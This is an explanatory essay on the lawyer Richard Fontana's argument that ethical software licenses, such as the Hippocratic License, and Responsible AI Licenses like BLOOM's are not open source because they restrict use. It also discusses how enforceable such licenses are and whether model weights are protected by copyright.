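# Richard Fontana on ethical licenses, Responsible AI Licenses and restrictions on how AI models may be used

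## Who is Richard Fontana, and what is a license that restricts use?

Richard Fontana is a lawyer who specializes in open source software, which anyone may use, change and share. He helped write version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3). From 2013 to 2019 he sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open source licenses and maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD) they must meet. From 2018, some developers released software under licenses that forbid uses they consider harmful, and AI developers later did the same with their models. Fontana holds that such licenses are not open source. He argued this about software in a 2020 article on the OSD, and later applied the same view to Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which restrict how AI models may be used.

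### Fontana's career

Fontana has a law degree from Michigan and a master's degree in computer science from Yale, according to Red Hat's announcement of his hiring. After working at an intellectual property firm, he became counsel at the Software Freedom Law Center, which represents free software projects. His main client there was the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GNU licenses. He represented it throughout the drafting of GPLv3, the first update of the GPL in over 15 years. According to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Welcomes Member-Elected Director*, he worked on the text with Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder, and the lawyer Eben Moglen. Red Hat Research Quarterly's *Richard Fontana* names him as one of the license's three principal authors.

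Red Hat, which sells and supports open source software for businesses, hired Fontana in March 2008, according to Internet News' *Red Hat Expands Legal Firepower*. He has worked there since, except for a period at Hewlett-Packard, though FOSDEM's *Richard Fontana* (2026) now lists his employer as IBM, which owns Red Hat. His job is relevant because a company that redistributes other people's code on a large scale has a commercial interest in license terms that nobody needs to interpret case by case.

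Fontana was the first OSI director elected by the individual members, and he chaired the committee that reviews new licenses. Josh Simmons, the OSI's president in 2020, credited him in the OSI's *Charting a Course for 2020 and Beyond* with defining a review process and moving the work from "knowledgeable hackers to expert practitioners". FOSS Force's *Copyleft-Next Building the NextGen Copyleft License* reports that Fontana lost a bid in 2025 to return to the board. That June he and Bradley Kuhn, who had also worked on drafting the GPLv3, revived a project to write a successor to the GPL. In *What's next?*, Fontana and Kuhn (2025) said they had learned from both the mistakes and the successes of the GPLv3 process, so he is not simply defending existing licenses as they stand.

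### How a copyright license works

Under copyright, only the author of a program may do certain things with it, chiefly copy it and make modified versions. Anyone else needs permission, and a license is that permission in writing. Authors often attach terms to a license, and the consequences of breaking them matter a good deal.

The Federal Circuit answered this question for open source in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model train software. Robert Jacobsen led a group that gave away DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips inside model locomotives. Its license let anyone copy and modify the files if they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product and admitted that it contained parts of DecoderPro. Jacobsen complained that the product left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.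 The trial court treated the license terms as covenants, or mere promises, which meant that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and it refused him an injunction.

The appeals court vacated that decision. It held that the words "provided that" normally create a condition, which limits the permission itself, so someone who copies without meeting the condition infringes copyright. Under the case law of the time, courts also presumed irreparable harm when infringement was likely, which made an injunction much easier to get. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school center whose lawyer had argued for groups supporting Jacobsen, read the ruling as strengthening public licenses generally.

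The ruling gives some hope to anyone who wants to enforce an ethical term through copyright. But the conditions in *Jacobsen* all concerned modifying and distributing the code, acts that copyright already reserves to the author. The court did not decide whether copyright can also enforce conditions on what people do with a program once they have it. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman says he thinks such conditions stretch copyright law in a dangerous direction, and he asks whether readers would like books to carry terms on how they may use the information inside.

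### What makes a license open source

The OSD has ten criteria. Several of them secure access to the source code (the text that programmers write and edit) and the rights to modify it and pass it on. Criteria 5 and 6 are the ones that matter for ethical licenses. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) states in criterion 5 that a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and in criterion 6 that it must not stop anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research.

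Under these rules, a license may warn users that export controls apply to them, but it may not include those controls in its own terms, even though users have to obey them anyway. The Open Source Initiative also says in its FAQ that an author can't keep "evil people" from using a program. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) quotes the reason: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

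The OSI's annotations give practical reasons for the two criteria. Number 5 is meant to draw in as many contributors as possible, and number 6 is mainly meant to rule out licenses that bar commercial use. Bruce Perens, who wrote both rules, gives a different account in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. He recalls that in the 1990s he came across a circuit simulator from the University of California whose license banned the South African police from using it. By then apartheid was over and the force had Black officers, but the ban still covered them. He wrote the non-discrimination rules into the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system, and those guidelines later became the OSD. If his memory is right, he had an ethical license in mind when he drafted the rules, so the definition does not exclude such licenses merely by accident.

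The older free software movement has its own definition, which reaches the same result on this point. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user must have. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. It is numbered 0 because the list had only three freedoms around 1990, and when the FSF saw that it had left out the most basic one, it put that one first instead of renumbering the rest. The purpose that counts is the user's, and a developer who passes on a program has no right to impose their own purposes on the people who receive it.

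Freedom 0 limits what a license may do, but it doesn't change criminal law. Stallman gives the example that someone who commits fraud with a free program can be prosecuted like anyone else. Developers may also decline to write a feature whose likely uses they dislike, but they may not attach a list of banned purposes to the finished program. Stallman objects to such lists partly on moral grounds, comparing them to selling pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. He also has a practical objection. An operating system consists of hundreds of components by different authors, and if each author banned something different, users would have to check many licenses before every task. He expects that most of them would switch to proprietary software.

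### A condition on sharing and a ban on use

Open source licenses also impose obligations on users, some of them heavy, so the objection to ethical licenses cannot be simply that they impose obligations. The two kinds of license differ in what triggers those obligations.

Section 3 of GPLv2 requires anyone who distributes a covered program in compiled form, which machines can run but people can hardly read, to also supply the source code or a written offer of it that stays valid for at least three years. Only distribution triggers this duty, so a bank or an arms manufacturer can run the program internally for decades without having to give anyone the source code. GPLv3 explicitly affirms the user's "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program". The duty to provide source code follows from a rule the FSF calls copyleft, under which people who pass the program on may not take away the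 freedoms they received with it.

The shortest example of a ban on use is in the license of JSON, software for a common data format. It is an ordinary permissive license with one sentence added: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." That sentence applies even to someone who never shares the program. In *Good and not Evil*, Meeker, a technology lawyer whose clients had asked about the clause for years, cites the FSF's verdict that it restricts usage and so conflicts with Freedom 0. The FSF added that the restriction might be unenforceable but that it could not presume so, and it rejected the license without settling the question.

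Calling a ban a "condition" does not change this, because criterion 6 concerns what the term forbids. The label matters for remedies, since under *Jacobsen* it decides whether the author can sue for infringement. The Affero GPL is a borderline case. As the blogger mjg59 points out, it requires that people who interact with a program over a network be able to download its source code, even if nobody has distributed a copy to them. But this is still a duty to share, and it applies in the same way to a hospital and a casino.

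### Ethical licenses from 2018

Meeker remarks that JSON's clause caused little trouble because most users could persuade themselves that they were not doing evil. Later licenses were more specific. The ScanCode LicenseDB's *Do No Harm License* (2018) preserves a draft from August of that year, whose authors wrote that they chose to "consciously take responsibility" for the infrastructure they build. In *Ethical Open Source*, Lifshitz (2019) lists some of the activities the license prohibited, including gambling, tobacco, nuclear energy, weapons manufacturing and deforestation. She found no project on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, that listed it as its license.

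A developer of Lerna, a JavaScript tool, instead changed its license to bar 16 organizations by name, including Microsoft, Amazon and Northeastern University, because they had contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The core maintainer, who had approved the change, soon reversed it and judged its effect "almost 100% negative".

The Anti-996 License of April 2019 is named after the schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, that was common in China's technology industry. It requires licensees to obey local labor law or, where that law is missing or inadequate, core international labor standards. Lifshitz reports that more than 100 projects had adopted it by that October. Meeker considered it the most professional of the group and the closest to meeting the OSD, but its drafters never submitted it to the OSI. It is not strictly a use restriction, because it governs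 how a company treats its staff, regardless of what the company does with the software.

### The Hippocratic License

The best-known ethical license came out of another dispute over ICE. In September 2019 the engineer Seth Vargo discovered that ICE was a client of Chef, a company that makes tools for managing servers. He took down Chef Sugar, a small library of his that Chef's customers relied on. Chef quickly put a copy back online, and It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide* explains that the library's open source license gave Vargo no way to stop this. Chef later promised not to renew its ICE contracts. Meeker attributes this to public pressure and calls the takedown toothless.

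Coraline Ada Ehmke wanted developers in Vargo's position to have a legal tool, and on September 22, 2019 she released the Hippocratic License. She was already known for the Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct that over 200,000 open source projects and organizations had adopted. In her launch statement, preserved in a mailing-list copy at Nexa, she observed that the GPS software that helps people find a restaurant also directs military drones to their targets.

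The license added one clause to the short, permissive MIT license. The clause barred anyone, including companies and governments, from using the software in ways that "actively and knowingly" harmed or threatened "underprivileged individuals or groups". It covered every kind of well-being, including physical, mental and economic.

The OSI replied on Twitter the next day that the license's introduction might lead people to believe that the license, and software under it, were open source. It said that neither was and wrote, "we ask you to please modify the language to remove confusion". Ehmke thanked the OSI, but argued in a post reproduced by It's FOSS that the structure of open source prevented developers from keeping their labor out of the hands of organizations like ICE: "That’s not a license problem. That’s an Open Source™ problem." Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* quotes her calling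 the OSD "horribly dated".

Perens replied at more length, in a post that mixes two separate claims. The first is that the license is not open source, because it discriminates against fields of endeavor. The second is that it would not achieve its own aims, because the clause requires far more than a copyright license can deliver, a court would find it unclear, and many of the worst offenders are governments that copyright law does not reach. He also thought that the license contradicted itself. The losers of a just war become underprivileged, and so does a software firm that free competition drives out of business, so the clause would condemn things that Ehmke presumably supports.

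By October the clause no longer contained the word "underprivileged", on which Perens's paradoxes depended. It now banned harm to anyone "in violation of the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights", which gave "harm" an outside standard. Ehmke argued that 70 years of cases and scholarship on the Declaration had made its meaning clear enough. Some projects adopted the license. Third Bit's *First Do No Harm* (2019) announced that TidyBlocks had adopted it and described it as a new open source license, which was the confusion the OSI had complained about.

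Version 2.0 followed in February 2020, by then the work of a group coalescing around the license's website (Mitchell, 2020, *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*). The new version forbade uses that violate any applicable law protecting human, civil, labor, privacy, environmental or similar rights. This created a third problem for businesses, in addition to the two Perens had raised. Kofman (2020), in *Rise of Ethical Source Software Licenses*, gave the example of a company that builds the software into a product for its customers and may itself be in breach if one of them appears to violate people's privacy. Investors who found such a component during a review might demand its replacement, which could be costly and delay a deal. Meeker doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client whether it complied with the license.

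### Version 3.0

In October 2021, the Organization for Ethical Source, a nonprofit that Ehmke co-founded, released version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, which expanded the single clause into a long contract. Sameeul Haque, an attorney at the Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote it. One aim, according to the lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021), was to offer the most enforceable ethical license to date.

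The core of version 3.0, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), is a set of ethical standards with references to human rights treaties. The licensee must not commit torture, use forced labor, discriminate, or interfere with workers' right to organize, and must give equal pay for equal work. None of these duties mentions the software. A company that underpays women in its warehouse breaks the license even if it runs the program only in its accounts department. Like the Anti-996 License, version 3.0 governs the user's conduct as a whole, so the term "use restriction" is too narrow for it.

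A project can add any of 16 optional modules to the core. The copyleft module requires modified versions to carry the same license. Another requires that 30 percent of the seats on any board of directors go to workers who earn no more than twice the lowest wage. Many exclude whole classes of user: fossil fuel companies, entities that conduct military activities, targets of the campaign to boycott Israel, and anyone who sells goods or services to a law enforcement agency. Read literally, that last exclusion covers a shop that sells paper to a police station. Such exclusions directly conflict with criterion 5, whereas the 2019 clause mainly conflicted with criterion 6.

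The enforcement terms are just as ambitious. A licensee has 30 days after notice to remedy a violation before losing all rights in the software, and loses them at once if a court finds that it breached the standards. People harmed by the licensee's supply chain may themselves sue the licensee, even if it was not directly responsible. In its answers to common questions, the Organization for Ethical Source acknowledges that no court has tested any of this, and says that if a judge strikes out one clause, the rest of the license survives. But under the license's text, the licensee's rights become void if a court invalidates any of the ethical standards, so a company that successfully challenged one would lose its rights in the software.

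The license's sponsors no longer disagree with the OSI about whether it is open source. In the same answers, they write of the OSD's rules on discrimination and fields of endeavor, "By design, the Hippocratic License does not conform to these criteria." They object to the rules themselves. Ehmke said in the Organization for Ethical Source's release announcement that traditional open source assumes that technology is neutral and that "freedom zero" is the only ethical stance that matters. Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) made the point more heatedly, asking critics not to claim that they were defending people's rights if the only rights they defended concerned commercial transactions.

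## Why does Fontana say that ethical licenses are not open source?

Fontana has mostly written about ethical licenses in pieces on other subjects. In *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, Fontana (2017) described how the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, stopped accepting the JSON license, which requires that the software be used for "Good, not Evil". He reported two separate objections to this requirement. People who want a principled way to classify licenses think it breaks the norm against restricting fields of use. Others object that "Good" and "Evil" have no definition, so users can't tell what the license allows. He treated enforceability as a further question, on which people disagree. Better drafting could fix the vagueness and might make the clause enforceable, but the license would still restrict use.

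He discussed ethical licenses more directly in a 2026 talk in Ghent. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reports that Fontana called them "principled, but misdirected" on one of his slides. Fontana said that they do not fit the accepted definitions because they discriminate against particular uses, and gave the example of a ban on any use that violates human rights law. He named the JSON license as their forerunner but did not mention the Hippocratic License. He does not mention it in his 2020 article on the OSD either, and the show notes of a podcast about that article, Sustain's *Richard Fontana on the Legal Side of Open Source* (2020), do not list ethical licenses among the topics. His view of the Hippocratic License therefore has to be inferred from his general statements, which is easy to do because version 2.0 forbade exactly the kind of use in his example.

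### The 2020 article

Fontana compared the OSD to a constitution in *Is it time to revise the Open Source Definition?* (September 2020). The OSI had amended it only once since 1998, and he could see the case for leaving it alone. But some license authors had tried to "game" it during review, and critics had begun to question the OSI's authority to say what open source means. He counted the ethical source movement among these critics, along with the companies behind "source-available" licenses. These licenses let people see the code but restrict what they may do with it, often to hold off competitors.

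He considered three ways the OSI could revise the OSD. It could rewrite the definition for style, or even replace it with the FSF's four freedoms, which he finds more elegant. It could change its policy and admit licenses that it had always refused. Or it could spell out what it already took the OSD to mean. He thought this last option was the most likely.

Fontana uses ethical licenses to illustrate a change in OSI policy. To accept them, the OSI would have to amend criteria 5 and 6 to allow the distinctions these licenses make between users or uses. Fontana called this "an entirely unrealistic but timely example" because he did not believe the OSI saw any fault in its policy worth fixing.

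That is a forecast about the OSI, and it doesn't show that an amendment would be wrong. But it does rely on a reading of the rules under which ethical licenses can be admitted only by amendment, not by interpretation. Ehmke (2020) was more hopeful about change, writing that April in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* that the open source community had a strong desire to evolve and "if necessary, to redefine itself". So far Fontana's forecast has held. In his 2026 talk he complained that nobody had yet revised the definitions, and FOSS Force reports that an OSI working group proposed making license authors specifically affirm that their licenses meet four of the criteria, including 5 and 6.

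Later in the article, Fontana makes a concession that weakens the appeal to those two criteria. He is discussing two licenses that stretch copyleft very far. The Server Side Public License, from the database company MongoDB, requires anyone who offers the program as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run that service. The License Zero Reciprocal Public License (L0-R), by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, effectively required people to publish software they made with an L0-R tool, even if it contained none of the tool's code. One could argue that these licenses discriminate, but Fontana finds that argument "not very satisfactory". He writes that any nontrivial open source license draws distinctions that someone could describe as discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavor. If criteria 5 and 6 forbade all such distinctions, they would rule out the GPL. Someone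 therefore has to decide which distinctions are forbidden, and the wording of the criteria gives little guidance on that.

The OSD also has no counterpart to Freedom 0, which Fontana called an unintended gap. He suspected that everyone who treats the OSD as authoritative assumes it contains this freedom, "implicitly or as an emergent property or otherwise". He guessed that the Debian developers who wrote the original guidelines had found it too obvious to mention. He proposed that the OSI adapt the FSF's simple wording as a new criterion.

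L0-R, rather than the ethical licenses, prompted this proposal. In a Sustain forum thread about *Is it time to revise the Open Source Definition?*, one reader could not see what was missing, since criterion 6 already lets people use software for any endeavor. Another participant answered that L0-R imposed obligations on people once they had run the tool, rather than forbidding them to do anything. Fontana's reading of Freedom 0 supports this answer, because he sees in it a kind of privacy right that frees users from having to report to the developer or anyone else. But the new criterion would also cover bans, since a license that forbids using a program to violate human rights does not leave people free to run it for any purpose.

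### Fontana's doubts about the OSD

Fontana had doubted the OSD for years before he proposed changing it. In *How Do You Define Open Source?*, Kerner (2012) reports on a talk Fontana gave at the LinuxCon conference that August, before he joined the OSI's board. "People just say OSI has a definition and that's that," Fontana complained. He wanted institutions to give reasons for their decisions about which licenses are open. He also suggested that a project might need to develop its code openly, for instance by accepting outsiders' changes, to count as open source.

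The following month he went further on the mailing list for copyleft-next, the GPL successor that he and Kuhn later revived. Fontana (2012) explained that he had removed a reference to the OSD from the draft because he no longer considered it a useful definition of open source, "to the extent I ever did". When the lawyer Luis Villa asked whether his criticisms also applied to the FSF's definition, Fontana granted that it had problems too. But he liked how the FSF published a short definition followed by commentary that it revised from time to time.

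After years on the board, Fontana still thought that reviewing a license meant more than reading the OSD literally. In December 2018 he posted draft guidelines under which the OSI would approve a license only if it met the OSD and provided software freedom. Villa asked what the test for software freedom would be. In *Proposed license decision process*, Fontana (2018) replied, speaking only for himself, that the OSD was itself one imperfect attempt to define software freedom. He worried that people would reduce it to "a narrowly-interpreted checklist". He said he could easily invent licenses that would pass a very literal reading but the OSI would never have accepted. When real licenses of this sort appeared, people often used criteria 5 and 6 to bring the community's older values back into the review. Fontana preferred to consider those values openly, case by case.

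Lawrence Rosen, a lawyer who had written an open source license, asked for examples. A lawyer at Qualcomm gave the Code Project Open License as one, which bars "illegal, immoral, or improper purposes". Rosen (2018), in *Proposed license decision process*, answered that the OSI had always rejected licenses with such limits.

Fedora, a free operating system that Red Hat sponsors, judges licenses much as Fontana describes. Fedora's *License Approval* says that specialists on Red Hat's legal team normally decide whether a license provides software freedom in light of "evolving community norms", and that they treat the OSI's decisions as persuasive but not binding. Fedora's *Not-Allowed Licenses* includes the JSON license, the Code Project license and the Hacktivismo license, an older attempt to restrict harmful uses. When Fontana announced that Fedora would stop allowing code under CC0, a public-domain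 dedication that withholds patent rights, he cited a consensus that had been building for a long time, as LWN's *Fedora to disallow CC0-licensed code* records, and not a numbered criterion.

### What carries the argument

Fontana's argument is based on the freedom to use software for any purpose, and OSI criteria 5 and 6 are imperfect evidence of that freedom. If the OSI deleted both criteria, he would presumably still say that an ethical license is not open source. This reading explains how he can concede that all licenses discriminate in some sense and still reject ethical ones, and why he wanted Freedom 0 in the text.

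The drawback is that nobody can then settle the matter by pointing to the OSD, because the argument rests on a norm, and norms change. An established norm is good evidence of what "open source" means, because a term means what the people who rely on it use it to mean. It is much weaker evidence of what the term ought to mean, and Fontana says little about that. The 2020 article assumes that Freedom 0 is valuable. In 2026 he agreed that open source is morally neutral, since its freedoms are available to everyone, and described the field as conservative because it clings to fixed definitions while conditions change. He added that he had been one of the gatekeepers. Stallman does defend the freedom on its merits, arguing that without it users would have to check hundreds of lists of banned purposes.

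### Is genocide a field of endeavor?

Participants on the OSI's license-discuss mailing list had argued over the wording in March 2020, six months before Fontana's article. In *How can we as a community help empower authors outside license agreements?*, the open source consultant Tobie Langel (2020) asked them to imagine the MIT license with an added clause banning use of the software to commit genocide. He argued that this license would meet all ten OSD criteria. In his view, committing genocide isn't a field of endeavor in the way that business or genetic research is, and the clause doesn't exclude a group because even people who commit genocide could use the software for other things. Langel admitted that the clause violates Freedom 0, but pointed out that Freedom 0 is not in the OSD.

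McCoy Smith, a lawyer, had already noted in the same discussion that "field of endeavor" is an established legal term. Smith (2020) had not yet seen an ethical license that satisfied the OSD. He now conceded that the OSI's annotation to criterion 6 was unhelpful, because it mainly discusses commercial use. But he asked whether a license could also forbid using software to promote socialism if the criterion protected only commercial use. He read criteria 5 and 6 together as banning any restriction on any user or use. In support, he quoted the FSF's statement that people may use GPL software to guide nuclear missiles or run a crime syndicate. Nelson (2020) more bluntly called genocide "exactly and precisely a field of endeavor", though he agreed that the example was absurd and thought a ban on use by the fossil fuel industry was a better test.

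Langel answered that the socialism clause would fail because it would stop marketers from doing their job. This reply hurts Langel's own case, because almost any purpose is somebody's job, including genocide, which salaried officials have carried out. Langel made a better argument in another reply, saying that if the OSI agreed with Smith, the fact that Smith had needed the four freedoms and an FSF blog post to make his point proved that the OSD needed tightening.

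Langel and Fontana mostly agree about the OSD's text. Both find Freedom 0 missing from it, and Fontana later proposed the fix that Langel's argument supports. The genocide clause is a real problem for someone who reads the OSD as a checklist. It is less of a problem for Fontana, who had said in 2018 that a license can pass a literal reading and still fail to provide software freedom. Langel did not expect the OSI to certify such a license, and described the clause as a contrived example to show that the two criteria are looser than people suppose. The restrictions in actual ethical licenses are much broader.

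### The GPL's ethical motive

Kyle Mitchell, who wrote L0-R, argues that if criteria 5 and 6 mean what they appear to mean, the GPL fails them. He points out in *This Mess We're In* that Stallman has always described the GPL as ethically motivated, and that its terms work against closed software and the companies that make it. Mitchell writes that newcomers who are told what the GPL prohibits and why will readily agree that it discriminates. The usual answer is that copyleft is a "condition" and an ethical clause a "restriction". He dismisses this as wordplay, because requiring people to share their code if they distribute a program has the same effect as forbidding them to distribute it without sharing. In his view, the early advocates of open source overlooked the inconsistency because they did not want to give up the GPL's prestige.

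Fontana conceded much of this in 2020. He can also accept that the GPL's author had ethical aims, because Freedom 0 concerns what a license does to users, not why someone wrote it. Mitchell is right that the condition and the prohibition are equivalent, but both apply to distribution, whereas the Hippocratic License restricts use. Mitchell's argument therefore succeeds against the text of criteria 5 and 6 but is much weaker against Freedom 0.

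The OSI has been inconsistent about which licenses it approves. When reviewers objected to L0-R, Mitchell pointed out that the OSI had earlier approved an obscure license with similar duties, one that the FSF and Debian regard as non-free. Fontana reports this in his article without disputing it.

In another essay, *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, Mitchell also criticizes Freedom 0. He calls "for any purpose" and "field of use" vague terms that activists apply to rules they dislike but not to copyleft. The charge of vagueness fits "field of use" better, since "any purpose" is broad but not especially vague. Mitchell also says that citing the OSD as the last word is an appeal to authority, which is close to what Fontana told his audience in 2012. The two differ on how settled the meaning of "open source" is. Mitchell thinks that the politics of open source are "hackable" and that nobody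 owns the phrase. If enough developers came to call ethical licenses open source, which Fontana's argument does not rule out in principle, the norm he relies on would be gone.

### Ehmke's case for authors

In LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020), Ehmke recalls coming to feel that the open source establishment was not interested in empowering developers to meet their responsibilities to society. In March 2020, while running for the OSI's board, she tweeted that the OSD grants rights to the people who receive software but "doesn’t give the creators any real rights". Ethical source, she wrote, "is about empowering creators". In *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, McOrmond (2020) shared the tweet with the mailing list and objected that protecting human rights requires taking power away from the owners of software, not giving them more.

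The tweet also puzzled the lawyer Pamela Chestek, since authors hold all the rights until they license some away. Smith (2020) then posted an altered version of the passage in the same thread, adding a few words about the right to charge money and changing "ethical source" to "proprietary source". The altered version made an equally good case for proprietary software.

These answers are legally correct. An author can forbid military use today, and the OSI has no power to prevent it. But in Fontana's view, software with that ban can't be called "open source". The name matters in practice because other developers and companies know from it that they can use the code without asking anyone whether their purpose is allowed.

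Ehmke also wrote that she could not think of anywhere in the modern world where "evil people" enjoy the full set of rights that everyone else has. Moen (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, gave counterexamples from his wallet, which held two library cards and his American Civil Liberties Union membership card. He added the county health agency, which protects evil and virtuous people alike. The library is his best example because it lends chemistry books without asking how readers plan to use them.

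Moen also made a more fundamental criticism than the one about fields of endeavor. He observed that the Ethical Source Definition, which Ehmke's group had published, did not give other developers the right to take over a program if its author stopped work, so proprietary software could qualify. He also claimed that its clause on asking companies for compensation conflicted with the OSD's ban on royalties, but that seems overstated, because asking for money is not requiring it. A week later Ehmke was still asking the list which specific points of her definition conflicted with the OSD.

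Ehmke's Organization for Ethical Source now concedes that the Hippocratic License is not open source. Its case rests less on authors' rights than on the human rights of the people whom software affects, which it asks developers to consider alongside their own freedom and that of their users. This argument is stronger than the one from March 2020, because someone under surveillance never accepted a license and gains nothing from Freedom 0. But it supports restricting use, not calling the result open source. The same web page still describes version 3.0 as an "ethical open source license", much the same label that the OSI had asked Ehmke to clear up in 2019.

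## How did Fontana apply this view to Responsible AI Licenses and acceptable-use policies?

Fontana wrote about Responsible AI Licenses in August 2023, about a year after AI researchers began putting large models under them. He concluded that, like ethical software licenses, they are not open source because they restrict use. He also had a legal argument against them that he did not have against the Hippocratic License. Copyright plainly covers a program's code, but it may not cover a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does.

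### The BLOOM license

BigScience, an open research collaboration, built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience (2022) wrote a license for the model that May. According to the RAIL Initiative, which has promoted use restrictions in AI licenses since 2019 and helped draft this license, it was the first open license specifically for a machine learning model.

Much of the license resembles Apache 2.0, a common permissive license for software. Each contributor gives users a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model and its derivatives, and a license to any patents they need. Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in an attachment. The restrictions cover only the model, and the source code remains under ordinary open source terms.

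The attachment has 13 items. Some forbid abuses, such as breaking the law, exploiting minors or harassing people. Others forbid things that are often legal and useful, including giving medical advice and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A researcher objected in a thread opened by yjernite, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, that the disclosure rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

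Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include the same restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with users, and must require those users to comply. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions (BLOOM trained further on new data) and other models trained on BLOOM's output to perform like it. The RAIL Initiative compares this duty to copyleft, which uses a similar mechanism to pass on freedoms rather than restrictions. Distributors can otherwise choose their own terms, including a paid commercial license.

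In August 2022, BigScience (2022) adapted the text into OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can apply to any model. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the two texts as almost the same. The word "Open" was added because people kept asking whether they could redistribute BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that a RAIL must include use restrictions and a duty to pass them on, and that it is called "Open" if it also lets people get the model for free and relicense it.

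The group does not claim that "open" here means open source. In its FAQ, it answers "NO" to the question of whether OpenRAILs meet the Open Source Definition. It adds that a model derived from an OpenRAIL model can't be released under an open source license either, because of criterion 6 of the definition.

### Who breaches the license, and who can sue?

Suppose B fine-tunes BLOOM and publishes the result, and C uses B's model to predict who will commit fraud. Item 13 of the attachment mentions this kind of prediction, but only as an example of generating information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum. If C supplies its predictions to the police, it breaks the rule. If C is a bank screening loan applicants, item 13 probably does not apply. Someone would have to argue instead that the bank violates item 9, which forbids harming people on the basis of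 "predicted personal or personality characteristics". Assume C works for the police.

If B passed on the restrictions, B has met its main duty and C is in breach. B can sue C because the agreement between them contains the ban. BigScience might also be able to sue C, since its license defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model, but this is less certain.

If B left out the restrictions and published under plain Apache 2.0, B is in breach. Paragraph 4 allows distribution "provided that" the distributor meets certain conditions, and the Federal Circuit read those same words as creating a condition in *Jacobsen*. BigScience could therefore argue that B infringed its copyright. C never agreed to any restrictions, but B could not grant rights it did not have, so BigScience might also claim that C has no valid license. It is less clear that the use restrictions in paragraph 5 are conditions,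 because they lack the words "provided that", although the copyright grant is "subject to" the license's terms. A later license from BigCode, a project for code-generating models, removes this doubt by expressly making compliance with the restrictions a condition of the grant.

In January 2023, Mitchell asked nearly the same question in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, with an online harasser as C. He asked whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company in the middle had to sue, and whether BigScience could sue that company if it did nothing. "I don't know," he wrote. The license requires B to make the restrictions enforceable but does not specify who may enforce them or whether anyone must. A victim would probably have to show that the contract was meant to benefit people like them. Mitchell pointed out that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit,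 was making a similar argument about the GPL in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio.

Fontana could imagine a stronger license that required B to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developers, and that let the people harmed sue. Because these terms were missing, he wondered how much the drafters wanted to pursue abusers and how much they only wanted to express concern. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion. It recommends talking to the violator first and, if a derivative appears without the restrictions, asking the hosting platform to take it down. A takedown could remove B's upload, but C would still have its copy.

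### Does copyright cover model weights?

BigScience's copyright claims depend on BLOOM's weights being protected by copyright. In *Generative AI and large language models*, an August 2023 article in Red Hat's research magazine, Sanjay Arora and Fontana doubted that they are. Arora, who leads AI work at Red Hat Research, was asked to explain the technology, and Fontana was asked to explain the licensing.

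They relied on *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case. Rural, a local telephone company, published a directory of its subscribers, and Feist copied listings from it for a directory covering a wider area. The Court held that Feist had not infringed copyright, because names and phone numbers are facts and listing them alphabetically involves no creativity. Copyright protects original expression, so the work Rural had put into its directory did not matter. The Court rejected the older "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which had rewarded such labor.

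Weights are also a large collection of numbers that someone has spent a great deal to produce. A file of numbers can qualify for copyright if, for example, it encodes a creative work, but Arora and Fontana did not think that weights encode one. They considered protection unlikely under current US law, but noted that no court had decided the question and that other countries might still protect weights because of the labor that went into them. Some models can reproduce passages from their training data, which suggests that their weights do encode at least some expression, but this would not help BigScience because the copyright in those passages belongs to the people who wrote them.

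Other lawyers share this doubt. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, said of a weights file, "It's basically data at that point." *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026), by RedMonk, an analyst firm that covers software developers, still described the law as unsettled.

Arora and Fontana concluded that if copyright does not cover weights, a copyright license should not be effective at controlling their use, "though there may be alternative legal machinery". They did not say what that machinery was, but contract law is the obvious candidate. RedMonk notes that AI companies already rely mainly on their terms of service when they object to distillation (training one model on another's answers).

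### C's case without copyright

Without copyright, BigScience can't sue either B or C for infringement. It may still have a contract claim against B if B accepted the license when downloading BLOOM. If B passed on the restrictions and C accepted them, B can sue C for breach of contract. But B may have lost no money and has little reason to sue.

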